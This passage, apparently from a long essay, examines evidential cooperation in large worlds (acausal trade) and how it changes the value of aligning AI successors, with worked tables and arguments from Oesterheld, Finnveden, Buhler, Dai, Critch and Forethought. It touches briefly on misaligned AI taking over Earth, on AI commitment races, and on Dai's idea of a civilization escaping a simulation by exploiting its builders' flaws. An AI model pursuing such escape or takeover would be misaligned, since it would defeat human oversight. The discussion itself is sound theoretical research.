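The main argument for wide correlation is that an agent's way of reasoning is largely independent of its goals. Oesterheld points out that decision theories are about how agents should pursue their goals, not which goals they should have. Even agents with terrible values can be excellent at reasoning about cooperation. In his example, twenty pure sadists play a game like Hofstadter's, except that the prizes are hours in which to torture someone. If they reason alike, each should cooperate, because they will then get more hours of torture in total.

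Some moral realists would object that all rational agents eventually discover the same moral truths, which would leave little to trade. Oesterheld replies that several rival decision theories recommend cooperating with similar agents, so an agent can cooperate without having found the correct theory. He also sees no sign that the values of people who think about these questions are converging. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the essayist Brian Tomasik both accept that acausal considerations matter, but their values differ significantly.

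These arguments show that agents with very different values could reason as we do, but not how many do or how much our choices reveal about theirs. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision procedures may be linked in practice, though he thinks the link is very unlikely to be strong enough to make cooperation much less important. He also argues from the number of agents. If our cooperation makes each of a billion agents 1 percent more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more cooperators. But this doesn't tell us how much we influence agents with different values relative to agents who share ours, because the second group may be just as numerous.

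Oesterheld's account of how reasons create correlations is more helpful. He argues that if you do something only for a particular reason, your act is no evidence about what agents unmoved by that reason will do. Someone who bandages her arm to stop the bleeding doesn't learn that people in general are likely to put on bandages. Similarly, if you help other value systems because you accept superrational reasoning, your choice is evidence only about others who accept it.

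This reasoning doesn't depend on any particular goal. Oesterheld describes a player named Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The rule benefits Dennis, but another player, Dana, has the same kind of reason to make an exception for herself. If Dennis acts on his reason, he should expect Dana to act on hers, so his choice is evidence about Dana's even though they want different things.

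Finnveden applies a similar argument to two groups of people who care about the long-term future. Those with upside-focused values prioritize creating a great deal of good, while those with downside-focused values prioritize preventing the worst outcomes, usually suffering. The case for helping the other group is almost the same for both, and people in each have thought about it in similar ways. So if an upside-focused person decides to help the downside-focused, her decision seems to be about as much evidence that downside-focused people elsewhere will help the upside-focused as it is that other upside-focused people will decide as she did. If so, she should be as willing to help downside-focused values as her own.

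Finnveden also gives an argument against this conclusion. Most of what a person knows about how people respond to such arguments comes from watching what others decide, so her own decision may be evidence mainly about people who are especially similar to her in especially similar situations. That similarity may include having the same values. The group of similar agents could be quite broad, so the argument still applies even if exact copies are too rare to matter.

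After weighing both arguments, Finnveden guesses that his decisions provide at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his. He concludes that he should care at least 10 percent as much about their values as about his own. The figure is an average over his uncertainty, and he calls the reasoning behind it speculation. For example, a person could reach 10 percent by giving the symmetry argument a 10 percent chance of being entirely right and assuming no influence over people with other values if it is wrong. The estimate concerns differences among humans and doesn't carry over to aliens, much less to misaligned AIs.

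Oesterheld finds it implausible that our cooperation would be evidence against cooperation by agents with other values. If you thought that 0.1 percent of the agents who had considered the matter cooperated, and then learned that one randomly chosen agent did, you would raise your estimate slightly. He also argues mathematically that if each of *n* agents either cooperates or defects, the average covariance between pairs of agents can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is close to zero in a large population, but can be as high as 1/4.

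This limit applies only to the average over all pairs. If there were two equally large camps with different values, and everyone acted like the rest of their own camp and unlike the other, the average would still be exactly −1/(4(*n* − 1)). So the limit doesn't rule out a negative correlation between agents with different values, which is the only kind that would matter here. The better reason to dismiss it is that we know of nothing that would make agents with other values choose the opposite of what we choose.

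### The case that correlations are fragile

In June 2023, Jim Buhler wrote the most detailed attack on wide correlation, which he later posted with a warning that it might not reflect his current views. He accepts the case for cooperating with distant agents in theory, but argues that it shouldn't change what people do. He calls two agents entangled if one agent's decision is evidence about the other's, and thinks entanglement has three conditions. The agents need compatible decision theories. They also need to process information so similarly that, given the same evidence, they would reach the same beliefs about whether they are entangled. Finally, the evidence they have actually encountered must be compatible. Buhler thinks Oesterheld often writes as though compatible decision theories were enough.

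Buhler thinks agents meet all three conditions less often than we assume. He imagines Alice, who wants to reduce suffering and has just heard the case for cooperation. Her response to an argument may depend on her mood and on the presenter's appearance, status or voice. She might draw different conclusions from the same fact if she heard it on two different days from two different people. Even two versions of Alice might therefore not be entangled.

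He then argues that agents who meet the conditions will usually share an origin. When two animals look and behave alike, the usual explanation is common ancestry, although unrelated species sometimes evolve similar traits. He expects unrelated minds to meet his conditions even more rarely. Alice's decisions are therefore most likely to be entangled with those of agents who roughly share her values, and these agents have little to offer her. If some entangled agents have other values, she can't assume that those values are typical of cooperators in general, because only agents with very particular histories would be entangled with her. She could try to simulate those histories, but this would take enormous resources. Buhler concludes that she should carry on as before unless someone finds a better argument, since she is more likely to waste her resources on the wrong values than to gain from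 trade.

The fragility objection is weaker than it looks. A bad mood or an unconvincing speaker could disrupt Alice's correlation with people who share her values as easily as with people who don't. If her influence on both groups falls by the same proportion, her relative influence stays the same, and in a large enough universe so does the case for a deal. Buhler's simplifying assumption that agents are either entangled or not obscures this. His argument works only if agents must have matching values to be entangled, and only the part about shared origins gives a reason to think so.

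But shared origins don't guarantee shared values. Upside-focused and downside-focused people belong to the same species and often read the same books. A large universe would presumably contain many civilizations much like ours, where people have the same disagreements. Buhler's argument is therefore a stronger objection to cooperating with minds of very different origin than to cooperating with human-like agents whose values differ from ours. If the argument is right, we have fewer possible partners, and their values are mostly ones already found among humans.

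*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections & FAQ* suggests that even if we correlate with only a narrow group of agents, their values might be roughly representative of a larger group, such as all civilizations that arose through evolution. This possibility bears on Buhler's worry about atypical values, but it assumes that whatever makes agents correlate with us doesn't also select for particular values, which Buhler denies.

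Its other answer is that agents may face the same abstract choice even when the actions open to them have nothing in common. Each can decide whether to commit to doing its best for the combined values of all the agents it cooperates with. A human and an alien might be in similar positions when they consider this commitment, even if keeping it would mean writing a book for the human and rearranging a solar system for the alien. This answer assumes that many agents would think of such a commitment, that they are able to make it, and that their situations are alike when they do.

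A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* questions the last two assumptions. A person can sincerely intend to help other value systems, but her future self will have to decide again when helping requires a real sacrifice. By then she will know a lot about her situation, and her decision may be evidence only about others in a similar one. She could try to change her own character, perhaps by living among people with different values, but this is much weaker than a binding commitment. Her decision also becomes more unusual as she plans such a change more precisely.

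This is a serious difficulty for humans, who can't reliably bind their future selves, but it may be less serious for an AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure. If so, a successor might cooperate across values even if the people who built it couldn't. DiGiovanni, however, doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and probably doubts it for advanced superintelligences too. He thinks agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. This is compatible with Finnveden's estimate, since a tenfold difference in influence would count as "much more". But if the difference is a hundredfold, little remains of the gains in the table above, and a more capable successor wouldn't necessarily recover them.

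### Whether correlations have a right answer

Buhler assumes there is a fact about whether two decisions are entangled. He admits this assumption is controversial but thinks his conclusions would hold without it. Evidential decision theory relies on an agent's beliefs about how likely outcomes are given each of her options, and we may never learn whether most of these beliefs were correct.

Suppose that two AIs, Alice and Bob, can read each other's code but can't work out everything it will do. Alice considers binding herself to a promise and tries to predict Bob's response. Based on other programs she has seen, she expects him to respond badly, so she doesn't make the promise. Bob has learned from different programs and expects that he would have cooperated. They lose a deal that both wanted, and neither discovers who was wrong, because Alice never made the promise. Predictions about options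 that nobody takes are never tested, so two very capable agents could agree about all of mathematics and physics and still disagree about how much one's choice reveals about the other's.

This problem doesn't by itself favour narrow correlation over wide correlation. But an agent who is sure that values are irrelevant to correlation still has to consider whether distant agents would agree, because Finnveden's condition for a deal multiplies the influence that each side believes it has. If we put our relative influence at 50 percent and the other side puts theirs at 2 percent, a deal is as hard to reach as if both sides had said 10 percent.

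There are reasons to expect some agreement. Agents use the same rules of thumb to think about the options they choose and those they reject, so if a rule often fails in the cases they can check, they should stop trusting it in the others. Agents who kept missing good deals would also have a motive to change how they estimate correlations. Oesterheld thinks the right answer would follow from a complete theory of how to learn from evidence and make decisions. He says such a theory would probably depend on an agent's starting assumptions, but that it still makes more sense to regard it as having a correct form. Nobody has that theory yet, and for now Finnveden's 10 percent and DiGiovanni's scepticism are both judgements that no experiment can settle.

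### Two wagers

One response to such uncertain probabilities is to look at the stakes instead. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2021) argues for evidential decision theory in this way. It adapts Newcomb's problem so that the $1,000 becomes one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the $1,000,000 becomes ten doses. Taking both boxes saves one more life, whatever the predictor did, but taking only the box that may hold ten doses is evidence that you will save ten lives rather than one.

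In a large universe, many agents very similar to you face similar problems, and your choice is evidence about theirs. This raises the stakes under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, *n* other agents are certain to choose as you do, and a life counts equally under both theories. Taking one box is then better by 9 × (*n* + 1) lives under the evidential theory and worse by one life under the causal theory. Someone who gives the evidential theory a 1 percent chance of being right should take one box if *n* is greater than 10.

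The argument assumes that it is rational to hedge between decision theories, as one might between forecasts. MacAskill and colleagues defend this with cases in which the stakes are high on only one theory. Suppose taking a second box gains you a stick of gum but is evidence that a million people will go without a cure. Leaving the gum seems wise even to someone who leans towards causal decision theory. They also imagine a book from the distant future that proves which theory is correct and costs $5 to read. It seems sensible to buy the book before making a choice that could save ten lives. Yet on either theory you would do better to keep the money and act at once, so only someone who takes her uncertainty between the theories into account has a reason to buy it.

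None of this shows that we correlate with agents whose values differ from ours. The agents in the example are very similar to the chooser, and the argument works just as well if all of them share her values. It may persuade a causal theorist to give up the extra dose, but it gives her no reason to spend resources on someone else's goals. As *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes, influence over exact copies doesn't affect which action is best in ECL, because the copies share our values.

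Treutlein (2018) argues in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* that cooperation with distant civilizations has practical implications. The idea behind a wager on high correlations is that if our choices are evidence about a great many agents, far more depends on those choices, so we should give that possibility extra weight. Buhler suggests that Treutlein's argument may give us reason to assume that some of the agents we correlate with have different values, though he reports that Lukas Gloor, another writer on ECL, raised objections that seemed compelling.

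Chi and Aldred illustrate when this works with a population of a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each agent can keep $1 for its own values or spread $3 over everyone's. The table shows how much better or worse spreading the money is for you than keeping it, under four hypotheses about your influence.

| Hypothesis | Influence over agents who share your values | Influence over agents with other values | Result of sharing instead of keeping |
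|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak and narrow** | 0.002 | 0 | Lose about $20 |
| **Weak and wide** | 0.002 | 0.001 | Gain about $9 |
| **Strong and wide** | 0.02 | 0.02 | Gain about $400 |
| **Very strong and narrow** | 0.2 | 0 | Lose about $1,940 |

If you are unsure only between the two weak hypotheses, you need to be about 69 percent confident in the wide one for sharing to be worthwhile. The stakes add little to the case for sharing, because even if correlation is narrow, your sharing is evidence that about 20 more of your allies give their dollar away. The wager succeeds when you are instead unsure between weak, narrow correlation and strong, wide correlation, because a credence of about 5 percent in the wide one is then enough.

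The last row reverses the result. If you are unsure whether correlation is strong and wide or very strong and narrow, you need to be about 83 percent confident in the wide hypothesis to favour cooperation. The narrow hypothesis is plausible, because our influence is greatest over near copies, and Oesterheld expects them to share most of our values. A wager on strong correlation therefore favours cooperation only if strong correlation also tends to be wide, which is the point in dispute.

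Wagers like these can resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines what to do. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* argues that small acausal influences are different because they are likely to add up. If you draw a great many balls from a box and each has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, you will almost certainly draw some blue ones. Similarly, if you have a small chance of influencing each of a vast number of agents, you very likely influence many of them.

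That reply requires the chances to be at least somewhat independent, and for agents with other values they may not be. If the symmetry argument is wrong, it is probably wrong about nearly all of them at once. Someone who gives the argument a 30 percent chance of being right should therefore think that her cooperation will probably bring her values nothing in return, however many agents there are. At those odds, cooperating is an ordinary gamble that a good enough bargain could justify, whereas at one chance in a million it would look much more like a case of Pascal's mugging.

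## What humanity's values gain under each kind of successor

If civilizations with different values do help one another, whether this makes alignment more or less important depends on how much humanity's values gain from that help under each kind of successor.

### Adding up the two futures

An aligned successor starts with everything reachable from Earth. It uses some of these resources for humanity's values and the rest for the values of others, and it receives help from elsewhere. A misaligned successor uses the resources for its own goals, which still benefits us if we care about what it makes. The value overlap measures how much we benefit. It is the value we place on a benefit to another agent's values, as a fraction of the value we place on an equal benefit to our own. Humanity's values might also receive some help from elsewhere, even though the successor doesn't share them.

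Let *R* be what Earth's resources are worth if they all serve humanity's values. An aligned successor gives up *s* of this to help others and receives help worth *h*. With a misaligned successor, the value overlap is *v* and the help that still arrives is worth *h*′. The value of alignment is the difference between the two futures:

(*R* − *s* + *h*) − (*vR* + *h*′) = (1 − *v*)*R* + (*h* − *h*′) − *s*.

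The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. Earth's resources are worth 100, an aligned successor spends 50 on other civilizations and receives 70, and a misaligned successor yields 1 because its values partly overlap with humanity's.

| | Aligned successor | Misaligned successor | Value of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No cooperation** | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| **Help comes only to successors that reciprocate** | 50 + 70 = 120 | 1 | 119 |
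| **Help comes either way** | 50 + 70 = 120 | 1 + 70 = 71 | 49 |

Someone whose work makes an aligned successor one percentage point more likely gains a hundredth of the figure in the last column.

Cooperation makes alignment more important if *h* − *h*′ is greater than *s*, that is, if alignment attracts more extra help than the aligned successor gives away. Here, the two are equal when 20 of the 70 units of help, or about 29 percent, would also arrive under a misaligned successor. If more than that would arrive, cooperation makes alignment less important, but only because humanity's values would lose less from misalignment. They are still better off with cooperation than without it under either successor.

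The last row makes sense only if the help depends on a commitment that an aligned successor would give up its 50 units, but not on whether Earth ends up with an aligned successor. If the help came without that commitment, an aligned successor could keep its 50 units and end up with 170, and alignment would again be worth 99. In the middle row, by contrast, cooperation can't make alignment less important, provided the successor accepts only deals in which it gains more than it gives up.

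The table counts the misaligned AI's goals only where they overlap with humanity's values, and it leaves out anything distant civilizations might offer such an AI in exchange for sparing humans.

### What the help depends on

If distant civilizations help because they predict what Earth's successor will do, they are trading with the successor and have to give it something it wants. An aligned successor wants humanity's values furthered. A misaligned successor may be just as good at trading, but if it wants paperclips, its partners will make paperclips. Humanity's values then gain only where they overlap with the successor's, so alignment is worth 119.

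The answer may be different if the help comes from correlation between people deciding today. Suppose a researcher gives some weight to distant values, and this is evidence that similar people elsewhere give weight to hers. That inference doesn't depend on what later happens to Earth. Oesterheld argues that this kind of cooperation can benefit agents who are unable to help anyone in return. He imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can be conscious. Luca thinks some universes consist entirely of computation, and that their inhabitants reason well about decisions but feel nothing. He can easily further their goals in our universe, but they can do nothing for him. Oesterheld concludes that Luca should still help them, because helping them is evidence that agents he cannot help will help him. By the same reasoning, distant civilizations might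 further human values even after humans had lost control of Earth and could offer nothing in return.

The one limit Oesterheld sets is that cooperators can leave out agents who don't cooperate at all. Cooperators lose nothing from this, because the exclusion never applies to them. It would exclude people who never accepted the idea, but not people who accepted it and then failed to align their AI.

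The amount of help might still depend on alignment. Oesterheld thinks that the gains should probably be in proportion to the resources each value system contributes, since otherwise agents with widely held values would have little reason to join. For example, a thousand civilizations with human-like values might have aligned successors that each contribute 50 units and together receive 70,000. If one of these civilizations instead loses control of its AI and contributes nothing, the group's share falls by 70. Their shared values then lose 119 units in all, the same as if the help had been conditional. The helpers can make this adjustment without knowing which civilization failed, as long as they have a good estimate of how often civilizations like ours succeed. Our own efforts are evidence about that rate.

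#### Bargains made in ignorance

Civilizations might also bargain before anyone knows how alignment will turn out. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) describes two agents who each have a 50 percent chance of acquiring power. Both may gain by agreeing that if only one ends up with power, it will help the other. They have to agree before they learn who has power, because the winner then has no reason to join.

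The earlier example of civilizations A and B, with 100 units each and square-root returns, shows how such a deal affects the value of alignment. Suppose each independently has an even chance of aligning its AI, and a misaligned AI produces nothing of value to either civilization. The table shows what A can expect.

| Arrangement | If A's successor is aligned | If A's successor is misaligned | Value of alignment to A | A's overall expectation |
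|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each acts alone** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **They trade only if both successors are aligned** | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| **Any aligned successor splits its region evenly** | 10.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

A does best overall under the arrangement in which alignment matters least. The benefit comes from diminishing returns. If value rose linearly with resources and took the same resources to produce in every outcome, sharing would only move resources from one outcome to another, and A's expected value would stay the same.

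These figures treat A's success as unrelated to B's. But B can help A only if B has aligned its own AI, and A's work on alignment may be evidence that B is doing the same work. If their outcomes always matched, the sharing arrangement would give A 14.1 when both succeeded and nothing when both failed, so alignment would be worth more than if each acted alone. Similarly, in the earlier example, if failure on Earth meant that the helpers had failed too, the 70 units would disappear and alignment would be worth 119. Real correlations must be much weaker, since success depends on much more than effort, but any such correlation raises the value of alignment above 49.

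#### Makers and their successors

An AI's decisions may be evidence about different agents than its makers' decisions are. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each build an AI, and each AI can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build an AI that always keeps its dollar, or one that pays when its own choice is good enough evidence about what Bob's AI will do. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob builds the second kind, which would almost certainly make the same choice as hers if she built that kind too. Her AI would then pay, because it would expect to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4. But Alice doesn't think her decision about what to build is evidence about what Bob builds or what his AI does. She sees no way that paying would make her side more likely to receive $10, so she builds the AI that keeps its dollar.

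Finnveden suspects that this holds generally. An evidential reasoner wants her successor to help the agents she was correlated with when she built it, and to ignore any correlations it acquires later. If humans reasoned this way and were only weakly correlated with alien civilizations, they would design an AI that declined deals it might otherwise have made with its alien counterparts. The argument assumes that nobody can predict or observe anyone else. If Alice and Bob could each see what the other had built, the cooperative AI would do much better.

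### Why near copies leave the ranking alone

Near copies that share our values multiply the worth of everything we might do. Suppose our decisions determine those of 1,000 such civilizations, counting our own. If there is no trade, work that makes an aligned successor one percentage point more likely is worth 0.99 on Earth alone and 990 across the group. Another project worth 0.5 on Earth is also multiplied, to 500, so the alignment work is still about twice as valuable.

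The multiplier cancels only if it is the same for both options. Finnveden points out that our influence on behalf of a value is proportional to the number of agents who hold it, weighted by their power, multiplied by their average correlation with us. In his example, ten times as many agents share a person's concern about suffering as share her idea of a good future, but they correlate with her half as much on average. Work to reduce suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to work towards that future. If so, she should worry more about misaligned successors that would cause suffering than about those that would leave the universe empty.

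### Influence over larger universes

So far, this section has considered only what is reachable from Earth. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) argues that this may be the smaller part of what is at stake for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. Astronomical waste is the enormous value lost if our universe's resources go unused. Dai suggests that there may be other universes with vastly more computing power than ours. Some of them may be simulating ours, in which case our decisions affect what happens there too.

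A civilization might escape from a simulation by exploiting a flaw in the computer that runs it or in the psychology of its builders. The builders might also let the civilization out because they are altruistic or want someone to talk to. A simulation may not be necessary, because a superintelligence in a richer universe might be able to work out what we decide without running our world step by step. Dai therefore proposes that a superintelligence descended from us should, if it judges this wise, spend some of its resources looking for universes we can influence and working out what to do about them.

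Such influence adds to what humanity's values gain under an aligned successor. If it were worth nine times as much as everything reachable from Earth, and the value overlap stayed at 1 percent, alignment would be worth 990 instead of 99, even without any trade. A misaligned successor could look for the same opportunities, but it would use them for its own goals. Of these routes, only the altruism of simulators might benefit humans regardless of who controlled Earth.

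A successor with good values could still fail to secure this influence. It might never think of the possibility, miscalculate what the influence is worth, or fail to work out how to value the strange things in other universes. No experiment would reveal these mistakes. Dai therefore wants AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to them.

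Dai is unsure whether the argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, but finds it much easier to accept because we would only have to put ourselves in a position to find out what to do, rather than pay the mugger. A later reviewer of the essay reached a similar view, and thought that negotiating with other universes should wait for minds far greater than ours that are confident in their philosophy. Until then, a civilization would need good values, good judgement and enough resources to act on them later, all of which it already has reason to want.

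One of Dai's earlier suggestions supports the opposite conclusion. Before learning which universe she was in, a person who wanted to maximize total welfare would have traded her influence in small universes for influence in large ones. Perhaps she should act as though she had made that trade. If so, and if our universe is small, an aligned successor with her values would use much of what it controlled here to promote the values of others.

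### How ordinary the terms might be

The norms governing such dealings might be quite familiar. In a common picture of acausal trade, two civilizations simulate each other simulating each other, and so on, until they reach a deal. Critch (2023), in *Acausal Normalcy*, argues that the civilizations would do better to write arguments or proofs about each other, which takes much less computation and avoids an infinite regress.

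Critch bases this partly on a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that all the civilizations support a certain norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the civilizations have a policy of supporting the norm if they can prove that □*x* would lead to *x*. It follows in six steps that they do support it:

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), by elementary logic.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because step 1 is provable, so any proof of *x* yields a proof of □*x* → *x*.
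3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, which is the civilizations' policy.
4. □*x* → *x*, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because the steps so far amount to a proof of step 4.
6. *x*, from steps 3 and 5.

The civilizations don't have to simulate one another. But the proof works only if the policy in step 3 is itself provable, so they have to know a good deal about one another's policies. The lemma shows that they could agree without an infinite regress, but it gives no reason to think that real civilizations have such policies.

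Critch also thinks that deals between pairs of civilizations matter less than what civilizations in general would want. A civilization that produces something many others value can earn rewards from all of them at once. Civilizations can also settle on shared norms and refuse certain trades to promote them. Critch regards moral philosophy as a rough attempt to work out such norms, and expects respect for boundaries to be among them. A boundary might be a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border, and respecting it means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent before they visit Earth or fill our surroundings with copies of themselves.

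Critch gives little argument for boundaries in particular. He points out that many people find a rule about asking before you enter someone's home deeper than a rule about following fashion, but leaves the full argument for later. A commenter on the essay worries that a being that knew it was the most powerful of all would have little reason to cooperate, so the norms might favour the strong. But if Critch is right, an aligned successor would give up less than the 50 units in the example by cooperating, because it might well keep such norms anyway. It would also need to know much less about what aliens want.

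Critch doesn't expect these norms to save us from a misaligned successor, because he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. He also doesn't think the norms make our survival less important. Most species want to keep existing and would be unlikely to agree to a norm against it.

### What an aligned successor has to get right

An aligned successor that spent 50 units on others and got nothing back would be worse off than one that did not cooperate at all. To gain from cooperation, it would have to avoid at least three kinds of mistake.

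#### Committing too early

In a commitment race, each party rushes to commit to a demand before the others do, so that the others have to give in. For example, two civilizations might be able to gain 100 units in total by cooperating. If neither commits, they split the gains evenly. If only one commits to accepting no less than 80, the other foresees this and settles for 20. If both make that commitment, they reach no deal.

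Suppose each civilization expects the other to make the same choice with probability *r*. Binding itself is then worth 80 × (1 − *r*), and waiting is worth 50 × *r* + 20 × (1 − *r*). Waiting is better if *r* is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. Civilizations that take their own choices as strong evidence about what others will choose therefore have a reason to wait. Finnveden makes a similar argument without numbers, saying that ECL might discourage premature commitments because they are often uncooperative gambles that may improve one party's position at the risk of leaving everyone worse off.

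Such races arise only if someone can foresee the commitment. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections & FAQ* expresses doubt that the idea makes much sense for ECL alone, where nobody checks what anyone else has done. The danger is greater with AIs that trade based on predictions, and an AI might commit itself before it or its makers understood the consequences. Finnveden suggests it may be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until both they and we are more competent.

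A successor that refused all commitments until it understood everything would miss some deals. A and B, for example, could insure each other against misalignment only by agreeing before they knew how things would turn out. But a successor that committed at the first opportunity might bind itself to terms it would regret.

#### Learning too much

An evidential reasoner can influence only what she doesn't yet know. Oesterheld illustrates this with a game for twenty players who reason alike. Each player mails in either a C, which gives every other player $2, or a D, which gives the sender $5. If they all send a C, each gets $38, and if they all send a D, each gets $5. One player is about to mail a C when a postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will send a D. Her choice is no longer evidence about theirs, so she switches to D, as do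 the others, who have heard similar predictions.

Good news would have been just as harmful, because a player who learned that everyone else was going to cooperate would also gain by defecting. The players can protect themselves by committing to cooperate before they hear any predictions, so that pessimistic ones can't become self-fulfilling.

A successor that studied distant civilizations to find out how many cooperate would be in the player's position. Oesterheld warns that even researching whether a compromise benefits you can be harmful if you haven't yet committed to it. But the successor has to learn what other civilizations want, and trade based on prediction requires it to learn a great deal about them, so it has to work out which facts are safe to learn.

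Finnveden offers a partial answer for cases where nobody predicts anybody. Suppose Alice is trying to work out how much influence Carol has over her. If Alice takes her own decision as given, the answer is always none, because nothing Carol does could change it. The same problem can arise with anything that her decision caused. Other evidence is safe in this respect. Let *x* and *y* be Carol's options, and let *x*′ be the choice by Alice that corresponds to *x*. If the probability of a piece of evidence *e* doesn't depend on what Carol does, then

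P(*x*′ | *x*) − P(*x*′ | *y*) = Σ P(*e*) × [P(*x*′ | *x*, *e*) − P(*x*′ | *y*, *e*)],

where the sum covers everything that Alice might find. The left side is Carol's influence before Alice looks, and the right side is the average of what it might be afterwards. Looking can raise or lower Alice's estimate, but she can't expect it to do either on average. Facts about her own bargaining position can still do harm, because they may remove her reason to make a deal.

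Finnveden also asks which evidence is worth paying for. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's. Each link has a 50 percent chance of being perfect and otherwise doesn't exist. Alice should pay Carol, because this is evidence that Bob makes the corresponding choice and pays Alice. For 10 cents, she can find out whether one of the links exists. The table compares three policies, assuming Bob adopts the corresponding policy if Alice influences him.

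| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always pay Carol** | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| **Check whether she influences Bob, and pay only if she does** | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| **Check whether Carol influences her, and pay only if Carol does** | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Checking her own influence is a poor policy for Alice, because Bob would then check his influence over Carol, and half the time he would find none and pay nothing. If Alice instead checks Carol's influence over her, Bob checks Alice's influence over him and pays in exactly the cases where her choice makes a difference. So it is most useful for a successor to investigate who influences it, or who influences its makers if it acts on their correlations. Finnveden finds this result puzzling, but it agrees with common sense in symmetrical cases, where two parties check whether they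 are similar enough for a deal to be worthwhile.

#### Cooperating at home

The accounting so far has treated an aligned successor as a single agent, but it might be a society whose members want different things. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research organization Forethought, imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as happy and flourishing civilizations. She values copies of herself 1,000 times as much as the shared good and other people's copies hardly at all, and she considers twice as much of anything she values to be twice as good.

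Suppose a galaxy full of the shared good is worth 1 to every owner, and a galaxy full of an owner's own copies is worth 1,000 to her. If the owners all act alone, each gets 1,000. If they all produce the shared good, each gets 1,000,000, a thousand times as much, because she values the shared good in all million galaxies. Any group of more than 1,000 owners would gain by agreeing among themselves to do this.

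The difference between cooperating and acting alone is large enough to undo the benefits of alignment. If a cooperating society achieves the 100 units in the first table, a society whose members all act alone achieves only 0.1 by each member's values, less than the 1 unit assumed for a misaligned successor. Both figures come from stylized examples, but they show that giving people control of the future isn't enough if they can't cooperate.

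Yet each owner has a reason to cheat. If she makes copies of herself while all the others produce the shared good, she ends up with 1,000,999. The owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough of them join, but a single refusal ruins it if everyone has to sign, and if 90 percent is enough, each owner can hope that the others will manage without her. An owner might even change her own values so that she no longer cares about the shared good and can sincerely decline to contribute. The organizers could commit in advance to including everyone who had ever cared about it, but owners might change themselves first, so the two sides would be in a commitment race within a single civilization. Forethought therefore favours governments that can tax people to fund shared goods, combined with a wide distribution of power.

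Another of Forethought's models shows why both matter. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each values copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. A single ruler with all the money would spend $400 on basic needs and the rest on copies of themselves. With equal shares but no way to coordinate, people would spend $4 trillion on basic needs and $96 trillion on copies. If they could coordinate, they would spend $99 trillion on the shared good.

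Evidential cooperation could solve the problem without taxes. If an owner takes her choice as evidence of what a great many agents elsewhere will choose, she can't expect to make copies of herself while the others produce the shared good. She should produce the shared good if, among the agents she correlates with, those who value it outnumber those who value copies of her by more than 1,000 to 1, with each agent weighted by the strength of the correlation. This is true even of a dictator who owns all million galaxies. The ratio depends on how strongly agents' values correlate with how they make decisions, and Forethought's writers disagree about that.

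The same reasoning could apply to a misaligned successor. If it cared even slightly about the good that humans share, and thought its choices were evidence about the choices of many others who also cared about that good, it might produce it instead of pursuing its private goals. The value overlap would then be much higher than 1 percent, and alignment would matter less.

Forethought is unsure how far these results extend to other kinds of preferences. People today tend to give a fixed share of their money to good causes, and rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar. If the galaxy owners did the same, coordination would not change how much they spent on the shared good. They might also agree on something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively. If a large coalition spent its galaxies on this, the result could be worse by our values than a million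 galaxies filled with copies of their owners.

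## How much weight other civilizations and distant AIs get

ECL could also change how bad it would be to lose control of Earth, because it may give us a reason to care about values we don't share. A weight between 0 and 1 expresses how much we should care. If someone else's values have a weight of 0.4, a benefit of 1 unit to them is as good, from our point of view, as a benefit of 0.4 units to our own. The higher the weight we should give a misaligned AI's values, the less bad it would be for that AI to take over.

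Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* derives a formula for this weight, starting with civilizations that arose through evolution and then turning to AIs.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose there are *N* distant civilizations, and everyone within a civilization has the same values. Let *v*(*i*) be our value overlap with civilization *i*. Finnveden assumes *v*(*i*) is at most 1.

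We can either benefit our own values by *x* units or benefit the values of one randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit. The second option stands for any project that helps a wide range of values, such as making a future AI less spiteful towards anyone it deals with.

Without ECL, we care about the random civilization only as far as its values overlap with ours. Benefiting it is therefore worth the average overlap,

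*f* = (1/*N*) × Σ *v*(*i*),

and we should benefit ourselves if *x* is greater than *f*.

With ECL, our choice is also evidence about what other civilizations do. Let *c*(*i*) be our acausal influence over civilization *i*, meaning the probability that it takes the action corresponding to ours because we took ours. Otherwise it acts independently of us. If it has no corresponding action, *c*(*i*) is 0.

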